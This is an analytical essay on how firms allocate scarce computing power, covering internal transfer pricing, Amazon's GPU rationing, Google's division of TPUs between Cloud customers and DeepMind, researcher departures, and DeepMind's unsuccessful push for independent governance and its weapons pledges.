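Negotiation uses what both divisions know. In the example, the cloud unit won't accept less than $3, and research won't pay more than $5 for its best hours, so they should settle somewhere between. They won't agree on a price for uses worth only $2.50 to research, which is also the right result for the firm. *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* (Baldenius et al., 1999) found that bargaining often works better than letting the supplier set a price based on its own cost figures.

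Bargaining takes time, though, and can discourage investment. A lab might spend a year adapting its software to the company's own chips and then find that the cloud unit has raised the price, knowing the lab can't easily leave. A lab that expects this will adapt its software less. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

### How managers' pay changes the result

So far, each manager has been assumed to care only about their own division's profit. Holmström and Tirole (1991), in *Transfer Pricing and Organizational Form*, studied how much of managers' pay should depend on their own division and how much on the whole firm. According to Baldenius, paying managers a share of the firm's profit reduces hold-up but exposes them to more risk. It also can't eliminate hold-up, because managers need separate incentives for their other work.

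In the example, at an internal price of $1, moving an hour from a customer to research's best uses costs the cloud manager's division $2 and gains the firm $2. If her bonus depends on a weighted average of her division's profit and the firm's, she will agree to the move only if the firm's profit has a weight of at least one half. For the product unit's best uses, the weight has to be at least two thirds, so most of her bonus would depend on businesses she doesn't run. An internal price of $3 removes the conflict without changing how her bonus is calculated, because her division earns the same from either buyer.

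Experimental evidence on how much shared rewards help is mixed. Kirby reports that a 1979 laboratory study found that rewards based on company results made negotiators less aggressive and slightly raised their combined profit. Another, from 1990, found that combined performance fell as rewards became more shared.

Headquarters may also need to set an internal price that differs from the market price. *Delegation and Transfer Pricing in a Principal-Agent model* (1991) found that headquarters should generally add a tax or subsidy to the market price when it can't observe a manager's effort.

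### How Amazon rations GPUs

Companies often combine prices with orders from management, and *Price, Authority, and Trust* (Bradach and Eccles, 1989) notes that they often use one to counter the other. Amazon's retail business expected to spend about $5.7 billion on AWS in 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon's retail business resolves internal GPU capacity shortage*, which drew on internal documents obtained by Business Insider. Yet some of its employees had gone months without GPUs in early 2024, and in the second half of that year the business was short of more than 1,000 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

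In July 2024 Amazon launched Project Greenland, which pools GPUs and shares out idle ones. By 2025 every internal request for GPUs had to go through it. Teams must have an approved project that is ready to start and say when they expect it to pay off. Amazon ranks the requests by several factors, including the financial benefit per GPU, and it can take chips back from an approved project for a more valuable one. Its guidelines call for decisions based on return on investment "layered with common sense considerations".

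While Amazon's retail teams waited for GPUs, other GPUs at the company sat idle. An Amazon job advertisement, *Senior Technical Program Manager, GenAI/ML GPU Orchestration Service, Alloy Greenland*, put idle capacity at 15–30% of allocated GPUs. Each team held its own chips, which went unused when demand dipped or work finished early. Amazon was recruiting people to solve this problem, so it had some reason to make it look large. An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider in 2025 that the retail shortage was over, but it isn't clear how much of this was due to Greenland, the orchestration service, and how much to new chips.

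Ranking projects by financial benefit tempts teams that want chips to inflate their profit forecasts, and a team may have used the chips before anyone can check its forecast. Amazon can take chips back, which limits the damage from an inflated forecast but may also push teams towards projects with quick results.

In July 2026, Shopifreaks' *Amazon is building a secret Alexa AI agent called Moonraker* relayed a Business Insider report on an Amazon project to let the Alexa assistant carry out several tasks from one request. A planning document projected GPU costs of over $100 million for the year and raised the possibility of delaying or scaling back the project.

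Shortages have since spread to ordinary processors, or CPUs. The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch* (2026) reported in August on a warning that AWS executives gave engineers in May. Internal waits for CPUs had grown from hours to days, according to Wallstreetcn's *New Trend in Agentic AI* (2026), and the executives wanted to keep enough capacity for cloud customers. Microsoft's stated priorities are the reverse. AWS told The Information that it was working with internal teams as it always had, and that it still met the overwhelming majority of internal and external computing needs.

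Ranking projects by financial benefit works best when people can forecast the results. The drug company that Kirby studied charged costs to individual projects in development but not to those in early research, and he suggested this was because early research is uncertain. Research on controlling future AI models is at least as hard to forecast, so it would probably rank low in a system like Amazon's unless somebody invoked the "common sense considerations".

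### Why safety testing needs more than a better price

In the invented example, an hour of computing for safety testing might be worth only $0.50 to any one division, because a safer model helps every division a little. None will buy the hour at $1, let alone $3. Negotiation won't help either, because the cloud unit can sell the hour elsewhere for $3.

The firm as a whole has more to gain from testing. Suppose each of the first 5,000 hours would save it $6 in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. If headquarters takes those hours from outside sales, the firm gives up $15,000 and saves $30,000, for a net gain of $15,000. Headquarters can pay for the testing centrally or offer the divisions testing hours for less than $0.50 each. Either way, it has to know what the testing is worth, which internal prices were supposed to make unnecessary.

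Another 10,000 hours of testing would save the firm $2 an hour and people outside it $10 an hour, for instance by making the model less useful to fraudsters. The firm declines because it could sell the same computing time for $3 an hour, so the testing would lose it $1 an hour, or $10,000 in all. Society would have gained $9 an hour, or $90,000.

Better internal prices can't close this second gap. At best, they lead each division to do what is most profitable for the firm, which in this case is to skip testing. The firm would test if courts made it pay for slightly more than a tenth of the harm to outsiders, or if its leaders were willing to give up $10,000 in profit.

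In practice, nobody knows that an hour of testing will save $6. A chief executive who guesses it is worth $2 will refuse it, and may never learn the guess was wrong.

The example also assumes that headquarters can move hours freely. A cloud unit that has promised its chips to a customer under a multi-year contract would have to break that contract to release them, which could cost much more than $3 an hour. Headquarters can avoid that cost by reserving chips for testing before the cloud unit signs such contracts.

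Finally, the example treats all hours as equal, although testing is most useful before a launch, when the results can still change the product or delay its release. A safety team that gets its 5,000 hours after the launch may find the same problems, but people will already be using the model.

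## Google: dividing its chips between Cloud customers, Search and DeepMind

Google has used both internal prices and central decisions to allocate its chips. It used prices first, at Google Brain, its American AI lab. Each researcher received credits to spend on computing time, and the price of an hour rose and fell with demand. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, who have since left to found start-ups, described the system in *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story carried by The Star. Goldie said some colleagues pooled their credits and used a teammate's while that person was asleep or on holiday.

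### From credits to central decisions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Brain had 10,000 chip-hours a week and 100 researchers who each got 100 credits a week. If they all spend all their credits, a chip-hour costs one credit. If half of them save their credits, the price falls to half a credit, and a project that needs 1,000 chip-hours takes the weekly credits of five people instead of ten.

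A market like this lets someone try an unpopular idea without first persuading a manager. But credits aren't money, so the price couldn't show whether Search or a cloud customer would have gained more from an hour. The market also suits small projects better than large ones, because a model that needed a million hours would use up everyone's credits for 100 weeks.

Large models became Google's priority after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its London lab, which had a more top-down structure. The company still keeps a pool of computing power for individual researchers, but Dai said supply is tight whenever Google trains a large model. In 2024 one training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work.

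Those projects lost their chips to a training run, not to a paying customer. Projects inside the research division therefore also compete with each other for chips, and a rule that puts research ahead of Cloud doesn't help an exploratory project in that competition.

### More orders than chips

By 2026 customers wanted the chips too. "Inside Google, every TPU [Google's own accelerator] has three suitors," the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg. The table combines figures from Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows* and Xinhua.

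| Quarter of 2026 | Cloud revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Cloud operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20.0 billion | 63% | $6.6 billion |
| Second | $24.8 billion | 82% | $8.8 billion |
| Third | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion |

The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* described the 82% as growth "in a quarter", but the figure compares the second quarter with the same quarter of 2025.

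Cloud's backlog of signed orders nearly doubled in the first quarter, to $462 billion, partly because Alphabet began counting TPU hardware that it will deliver to customers' own data centres. The company expected just over half of the backlog, or at least $231 billion, to become revenue within two years. That averages about $29 billion a quarter, compared with Cloud's quarterly revenue of $20 billion at the time. Google had therefore committed to a large increase in supply to customers before it knew what DeepMind or Search would need. By the end of June the backlog was $514 billion, up from $106 billion a year earlier.

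One of the largest customers is Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*, Anthropic announced plans to use up to one million TPUs, a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that would add well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, August 2026) that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped from mid-2026 to the end of 2027 would be sold directly to Anthropic, in addition to those it rents. Google can take back rented chips when the contract ends, but not chips it has sold.

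Forecasts of these sales vary widely. Morgan Stanley expected TPU system sales of $84 billion in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. SemiAnalysis projected about $120 billion by the end of that year.

Google also lacked the capacity to meet customers' demand, so it limited Meta's use of Gemini, and Meta told its staff to use it more sparingly, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in April that Cloud's revenue would have been higher if the company could have met demand.

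### How Google's leaders explain the division

Pichai said in April that allocation starts with what DeepMind needs to train frontier models, because they are "a foundation for everything we do". Google then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud. He repeated that order in July, when an analyst asked how the company divides its TPUs. According to Statementdog's record of the call, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, Google was also using computing capacity from other companies, such as SpaceX, to serve large customers until it had enough of its own.

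The rule sets the order in which chips are allocated but not the amounts. Headquarters still decides how many chips DeepMind "needs", and a low estimate would leave plenty for customers without breaking the rule. Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* noted that Pichai said at Google's cloud conference in April that half of the company's capital spending was going towards Cloud. Alphabet's capital budget for the year was then $175–185 billion, so Cloud's half would be at least $87.5 billion.

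Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told Stratechery that he and the other leaders meet Pichai regularly to balance their priorities. He also said that his team delivers the infrastructure for all of Alphabet. If so, the executive with the most to gain from selling chips also knows a lot about how many Alphabet has and when more will arrive. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, that information could give him real authority over allocation even though Pichai has formal authority.

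Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that the company allocates infrastructure costs to each division according to how much it uses. She didn't say whether those costs include the revenue Google gives up by not selling that capacity to outside customers.

When Stratechery asked whether Google still wins if Anthropic takes business from Gemini, Kurian answered that Google is a "platform player" and should earn money from its technology in as many ways as possible. He didn't see the choice as "zero sum". TPU sales pay for research, and higher volumes get Google better terms from suppliers. Outside customers can also use chips that would otherwise sit idle at night, when fewer people use Search and the Gemini app.

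The argument about idle chips is the weakest, because a training run can use them at night too, and Anthropic's large, long-term orders are very different from renting out spare hours. The argument about money is better, because Cloud's profits help pay for the data centres DeepMind will use in a few years, though they can't give it more chips this month. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time since 2004, according to Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers*, so Alphabet would find those data centres harder to afford without Cloud's income.

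CNBC reported in August that many researchers were frustrated by their limited access to TPUs. A source told CNBC that Google plans capacity years ahead, but priorities can shift with little notice, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. Pichai called computing power for frontier models Google's "first priority". Both accounts can be true if DeepMind gets chips before other divisions but most of its share goes to Gemini.

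### How chips steer researchers

In the summer of 2025 Dai photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. He wanted to build AI that understood images better, but after talking to colleagues he concluded that he would never get enough computing power inside Google. He left and founded Elorian to work on the problem.

Researchers who stay have good reason to choose other topics. Dai said people who want more chips often pick short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, described a "carrot of compute and promo" (promotion) for those who join the big training run, and a "stick that you won't have any accelerators if you don't". A lack of chips for experiments can therefore discourage work on a topic even if Google hasn't forbidden it.

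This can also hurt Gemini. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on it, thought Google was giving too little computing power to post-training, the stage that adapts a trained model to particular kinds of work. He and a colleague believed reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, would be the next advance, and they left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI.

Google also offered Goldie more computing power to stay when she was planning to leave. This resembles Scharfstein and Stein's model, in which a chief executive keeps a manager with an outside offer by giving him more resources instead of cash. Goldie left anyway and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $335 million. She said Ricursive had obtained about as much computing power as Google had offered her, and that she no longer had to ask "10 layers above me for permission".

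Dai, Goldie and Antonoglou all run companies that compete with Google for staff and investors, so they benefit if people think researchers are better off outside Google. In a statement to Bloomberg, Google described a "rigorous, ongoing process" that balances the needs of customers and users with long-term research, but didn't deny any of the particular episodes.

### Why so many people left

In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. In August Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop.

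*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports several reasons employees gave for the departures. Rivals were offering a lot of money, and some engineers wanted shares in AI labs before those labs went public. Others were frustrated that Google had fallen behind, or were exhausted. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". Google replied that people often move between technology companies, and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work.

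The chip shortage explains Dai's departure better than Shazeer's, because Dai's project had no claim to priority, while Shazeer helped lead the project that had it. Google's head of data centre design also joined Anthropic (Udinmwen, *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic*, 2026), as did a veteran of its chip business (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware*, 2026). People who build data centres and chips don't need an allocation of chips for research, so pay, shares or the work itself probably mattered more to them.

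The explanations also overlap. Two people told Reuters that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders had left too few resources for coding, where Google then fell behind (Cai, 2026, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). Google declined to comment on their account. If the two people are right, a shortage of chips contributed to the frustration that employees described to Nolan as a separate cause.

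Dean's own reason, which he gave to the New York Times, was that outside a public company his team could make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and provide its cloud services. A researcher who was short of chips as a Google employee may therefore get them under contract as a Google customer. "No one's going to take it away from you," Dai said of the computing power that a start-up pays for.

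### The August 2026 leadership change

Google announced Dean's departure on the same day in August that Demis Hassabis handed DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, though a spokesperson told Axios the moves were unconnected. Cai recounted that Dean had led Brain and Hassabis had led DeepMind until the labs merged in 2023, so both labs lost their long-time leaders at once.

Much of the responsibility had shifted before the formal change. Hassabis had passed responsibility for managing Gemini to his deputies shortly after the project began in 2023, two of Cai's sources said, and Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. Kavukcuoglu had also moved from London to Google's headquarters in California. Even before the move, he was the main contact between DeepMind and Cloud, rather than Hassabis. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu now has the final say on major decisions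 for DeepMind.

One source told Reuters that senior cloud leaders expected his appointment to ease their tensions with DeepMind over TPUs. That could mean he will give up chips more readily, or only that the two units will settle disputes faster. Google disputed that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, holds no executive title. A source told Reuters that he has nonetheless used his standing to push resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Google declined to answer questions about his role.

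The change made exploratory research more vulnerable. Some of the leaders who left had given their staff unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google didn't immediately say what would happen to those teams.

### Whether Cloud won

Two days after the announcement, Kan and colleagues wrote that the Gemini and Cloud teams had fought over chips and that it was now "clear that Thomas Kurian won". They put Google's chances of building a leading model again at zero. Their main evidence was that Google had sold chips to Gemini's competitors on long contracts. They argued that Meta and SpaceX also sell spare capacity but can take it back for their researchers.

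This is the interpretation of one firm, SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of the AI business to investors. It also compared Gemini's revenue in mid-2026, about $12 billion a year, with the nearly $200 billion it expected Cloud to earn from outside AI customers and TPU sales by the end of 2027. That comparison mixes a current figure with a forecast and leaves out what Gemini contributes to Search, which earned $63 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua.

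Google's account was very different. Besides Pichai's "first priority" comment, the company had told investors in July that it had begun its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4. (Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of building a model.) In late October Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, designed for long-running tasks such as coding, and it topped the model rankings, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026).

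SemiAnalysis was therefore wrong that Google could no longer build a leading model. It correctly predicted that Cloud would grow faster, as growth rose from 82% to 103%. But Gemini 4's large training run began before the August change, so the model's success shows that DeepMind got enough chips under the old arrangement. A better test of the new arrangement will be whether DeepMind gets enough chips for Gemini's next large run while Google delivers the TPUs it has sold, most of which are due in 2027.

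### What the shortage meant for safety research

The reports from Bloomberg, Reuters and Fortune contain no figures for the computing power of DeepMind's safety teams, before or during the shortage. McGrath's account is the closest to direct evidence. He is now chief scientist at Goodfire, a start-up that studies how AI models work internally, which is useful for detecting dangerous behaviour. But his warning about losing accelerators applied to researchers in general, and he left Google in 2023, well before the worst of the shortage. A DeepMind safety researcher who resigned in June 2026 cited Google's Pentagon deal as the trigger, not a lack of chips.

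There is fairly good evidence that exploratory work lost out. Several former employees described it independently, and Dai gave a specific example, the 2024 pause. Safety work may have lost out too, but this is an inference, and how plausible it is depends on the kind of safety work.

Research on controlling future models resembles the projects that lost chips, because it may not improve the next Gemini. If DeepMind's managers treat it like other exploratory research, it has probably lost chips too. However, some of it needs only small models, and protecting a team that uses 1% of the lab's chips would take little from other projects. Brin's push for self-improving AI makes this research more urgent but also adds more work that needs the same chips.

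Safety evaluations are in a stronger position because Google needs them to release Gemini. They may get chips as part of the highest-priority project, though testers can still run short of time before a launch. Product safety work also benefits from being closely tied to products Google wants to ship.

The chips that DeepMind doesn't get may still support safety work elsewhere. Anthropic has its own safety policies and research, and it refused to drop its limits on military use when Google and others signed deals with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and estimates that less than a third of that went on serving customers. Most of the rest went on research and development, which includes making models more capable as well as safer. A chip that Google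 sells to Anthropic might therefore support more safety research than it would have at DeepMind, but it also helps a rival pressure Google to release its next model sooner.

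## DeepMind's failed attempt to win independent governance, 2014 to 2021

DeepMind's founders tried to settle who would control advanced AI before Google had much reason to fight over it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the London lab in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wanted Google's money and computers, but they didn't want an advertising company to control any AGI they built. They negotiated for independent governance for years after selling the lab to Google, but the effort failed in 2021.

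Sebastian Mallaby, who recounts these events in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), had more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis (Council on Foreign Relations, *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*), so his account may reflect Hassabis's view better than Google's. Hodson's earlier *DeepMind and Google* (2019) has the opposite weakness, because Hassabis refused to speak to him. It drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous.

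### What Google agreed to in 2014

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to Hodson. Hassabis had other options. DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on Mallaby's book, reports that Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis thought Mark Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about Google too, but he disliked fundraising.

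The ethics board is the best-documented term of the sale. Within weeks, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on one. The public learned little more about it. In October 2017, Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) reported that the board had convened in early 2016 but that its members and the subjects they discussed were still unknown. DeepMind was then launching a separate Ethics and Society unit.

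There is weaker evidence for a stronger term, which would give the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that Google and DeepMind had agreed to this in an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" signed in the year before the sale. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind wouldn't answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

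The agreement may not have given DeepMind the solid legal backing that Hodson's source believed it did. It covered only AGI, so Google kept an owner's usual rights over anything less advanced, and somebody would have had to decide when a system counted as AGI. Google was also DeepMind's only shareholder after the sale, and a sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors, who decide whether the company goes to court. The agreement would have protected DeepMind much better if the founders or an outside body could enforce it themselves, but it isn't publicly known whether they could.

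The third term barred military use of DeepMind's technology, though Google now sells DeepMind's AI to armed forces. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) put it to Hassabis that he had signed a contract containing this term in 2014. Hassabis denied that he had compromised but didn't dispute that the contract had existed. His response is better evidence than an anonymous source, but it doesn't reveal the contract's wording.

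### From an ethics board to a separate company

Mallaby reports that a safety board met in 2015. Silicon Republic gives a later date for the ethics board, which may refer to a different stage of the same body, or one of the dates may be wrong. The meeting didn't transfer any rights. According to Hodson, the board would take control only once DeepMind had built AGI, which many people then thought was decades away. Until then, the board could give advice that Google was free to ignore.

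The founders next sought a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members. Either side could have won a majority with the support of two independents. Alphabet, which had the final say at the time, would have needed to persuade outsiders on any matter within the board's powers.

If Alphabet had chosen those outsiders, it would in effect have filled six of the nine seats. If both sides had to agree, they would probably have picked cautious people who alarmed neither side. Google could have accepted this plan more easily than later ones, because a shared board doesn't by itself change who owns the shares or receives the profits. Google would have given up almost nothing if the board were only advisory, but a board with binding votes could have blocked a product that Google had paid for.

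Google later had trouble with a much weaker outside board. In 2019 it set up an eight-member council to consider concerns about its AI work, with four meetings planned for that year. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that Google scrapped the council after little more than a week, amid controversy over several members. A board that could overrule Alphabet would have needed members who commanded far more trust.

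The founders also proposed turning DeepMind into what they called a "global interest company". This was probably the same as, or close to, the proposal Parmy Olson described in the Wall Street Journal in 2021, which the Verge summarised that May in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Olson's sources said the founders had suggested a nonprofit's legal structure because technology this powerful "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity".

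Besides shifting voting power, making DeepMind a nonprofit would have ended Google's claim on the lab's earnings, because a nonprofit can't pay profits to an owner. Google would probably also have lost the right to choose the directors. Google replied that the plan didn't make sense given how much money it had put into the lab.

Some invented figures show why. If Google expects to spend $5 billion on DeepMind over ten years for a 10% chance of a technology worth $100 billion, its expected return is $10 billion and its expected profit is $5 billion. If an independent board has a 50% chance of withholding the technology, the expected return falls to $5 billion and the expected profit to zero.

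A licence to use DeepMind's inventions would have restored some of that value. But the founders most wanted independent control of the most powerful systems, which were also worth the most to Google. A deal that gave Google everything except AGI would therefore have excluded the most valuable technology.

### The threat to leave

According to Mallaby, DeepMind's founders looked for outside funding so that they could threaten to leave. Several weaknesses made this threat less credible.

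The first obstacle was Google's ownership of DeepMind. Investors could promise the founders any sum, but they couldn't buy DeepMind unless Google agreed to sell. Without Google's consent, the founders could only leave as individuals and start again, and they would have needed many of their researchers to follow them.

The second was money. DeepMind raised £2 million in its early days, £1.4 million of it from the investor Peter Thiel. By 2017 it was spending £200 million a year on staff alone. Hodson reports that it lost £282 million that year and billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. If it had no other income, this covered about 16% of its costs. The £54 million was an internal price, so it may not show what DeepMind's work was worth to Google. But an outside investor would have had to replace nearly all of DeepMind's funding, including what it earned from selling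 services to the company it was leaving.

Chips were even harder to replace. Perrigo notes that building AGI takes computing power that only a few technology giants have, which gives Google "more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit". An investor with a billion dollars could have paid researchers for several years, but the lab would still have had to rent computers, perhaps from Google or one of Google's rivals.

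The founders had some bargaining power. Many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and Google preferred to keep them in London rather than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought Google good publicity, especially when its AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Hodson describes the lab's carefully staged announcements as a way of "managing up", which is close to what economists call influence activity. DeepMind also boasted that its algorithms for cooling data centres saved Google money, but some insiders told Hodson that this was overblown.

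Google could also make leaving expensive. The founders had to wait for part of their payment from the sale, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the date back by two years. Hodson valued Hassabis's stock at about £100 million but didn't think money would decide what Hassabis did. It may have mattered more to the early employees a new lab would have needed.

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority helps explain the founders' position. Google, as the owner, had the formal right to decide, but DeepMind had real authority over its research because its scientists knew which projects were promising and Google's executives mostly didn't. Hodson found in 2019 that Google had not interfered much. The founders were trying to turn this freedom into a legal right, but knowing the most about AI research gave them no control over the Alphabet budget and data centres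 they needed.

DeepMind's freedom was safest while its work had little commercial value. Once the technology could earn or save Google a great deal of money, Google's executives would have more reason to learn about it and intervene. DeepMind would therefore most need a legal right to independence when Google was least willing to grant one.

### Google's draft and DeepMind's health business

In 2017 Google returned a draft agreement with its changes marked, according to Mallaby. Google hadn't refused to negotiate, so the founders could still hope for a deal. But it kept all its rights during the talks and had no deadline.

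DeepMind's founders were also losing their best ally, Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then Alphabet's chief executive. Hodson described Page as a sympathiser who once said he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Mallaby documents significant tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. *Book review* describes Pichai as focused on the nearer term and Google's founders as too inactive to offset his influence. Pichai replaced Page as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019.

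During the negotiations, Google absorbed DeepMind Health, a project led by Suleyman. The project had built an app called Streams to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, and it had signed agreements with four large British hospitals. Google created its own health division in November 2018. The announcement that DeepMind Health would join it came five days later, and the hospitals got three days' notice.

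Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind told Hodson that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent. It also said everyone had agreed the merger made sense and would bring more resources. Some of the health team were angry, and people close to the team expected more departures. The protections in the 2014 agreement concerned AGI, so they didn't obviously cover a team making an app for hospital doctors.

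DeepMind's treatment of its own overseers somewhat weakens its case for independence from Google. Suleyman, a DeepMind founder, had set up an independent panel to review the company's health work. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was window-dressing. Several people told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, defended it as more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak openly. If Bracken's complaint was fair, Suleyman had refused an outside panel the kind of power that DeepMind was seeking from Google.

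### The end of the talks

DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the negotiations were over. Olson reported that a council "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would oversee its future work. This was the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. The abandoned plan for a nine-member board would have given Alphabet's people a third of the seats. The Verge noted that Olson's report didn't mention what had become of the original ethics board. DeepMind said it had explored various structures over the years and was proud to have "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

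Google had good reasons to refuse. The purchase price and DeepMind's losses for 2017 and 2019 alone came to about $1.6 billion, and Google's total spending over the period was higher. Alphabet's directors owe duties to its shareholders. Courts give directors wide discretion, but Alphabet's would have had trouble justifying a decision to give up control of a lab and keep funding it. An independent DeepMind could also have withheld its best work from Google or shared it with a competitor, weakening the business that funded it.

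An independent board also might not have made safer decisions. Its members might have known little about the technology and relied on DeepMind's founders for information, and the founders badly wanted to build AGI. In that case the lab would have held most of the real authority, with no parent company able to overrule it. The founders' best reply is that Google's executives had a financial reason to release powerful systems early, while at least some members of a mixed board would not have had one.

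The outcome only loosely fits the prediction that headquarters won't honour a promise of independence once it becomes expensive. There is no public evidence that Google broke the AGI agreement, because the condition for using it hadn't arisen. Google mainly refused to promise more. The health merger fits better, although that promise was about patient data and DeepMind disputed that anyone had broken it.

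### Hassabis's change of mind

According to *Book review*, Hassabis seems to have accepted losing significant control in the sale because he had decided to put science first. Mallaby recounts that he later came to believe that influence inside a company matters more than its formal structure. His career gave him some grounds for this view. Years of negotiating over structures had won him little, but the 2023 merger with Brain put him in charge of the combined lab. In that role, he could argue about a release with Google's other leaders while they were still deciding, and he understood the models better than most of them did.

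This belief is also convenient for someone who asked for formal power and didn't get it. When Perrigo asked about the ban on military work, Hassabis said that the world had become more dangerous and that "nothing's changed about our principles". He described the central principle as requiring that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Unlike a ban on military work, that requirement gives answers that depend heavily on the judgement of whoever weighs the benefits and risks.

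Hassabis still sees a role for formal rules. In 2026 he called for a standards body within the US government to govern frontier labs, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. His model was FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body could bind Google without requiring it to give up any of its shares. It would also bind Google's competitors, which answers one of the company's better objections to acting alone.

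Personal influence also can't be handed to a successor, as a board seat can. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reported that when Hassabis gave up running the lab in August 2026, engineers said they worried that the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down, though Google disputed this.

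## Google's military contracts and DeepMind's pledge on weapons

When DeepMind's founders sold their lab to Google in 2014, they secured a ban on military use of its technology. Google made its own public promise about weapons in 2018 and withdrew it in 2025. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

### Project Maven and the promises of 2018

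Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage, partly to help find targets. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's role in it, and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first and then chose not to renew the contract, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Diane Greene, then head of Google Cloud, announced the decision to staff, and Sundar Pichai published Google's AI Principles soon afterwards.

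The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That year, DeepMind, its founders and Jeff Dean signed a separate public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026, quotes both texts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

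Nobody outside Google could enforce either promise. The pledge also covered only DeepMind and the individuals who signed it, not Google Cloud, which sells the models DeepMind builds.

Turner credits the principles with Google's decision in 2018 to drop a bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. If he is right, headquarters at first kept this promise even when it meant giving up a chance at a large contract, which counts against the prediction that it breaks promises once they become expensive.

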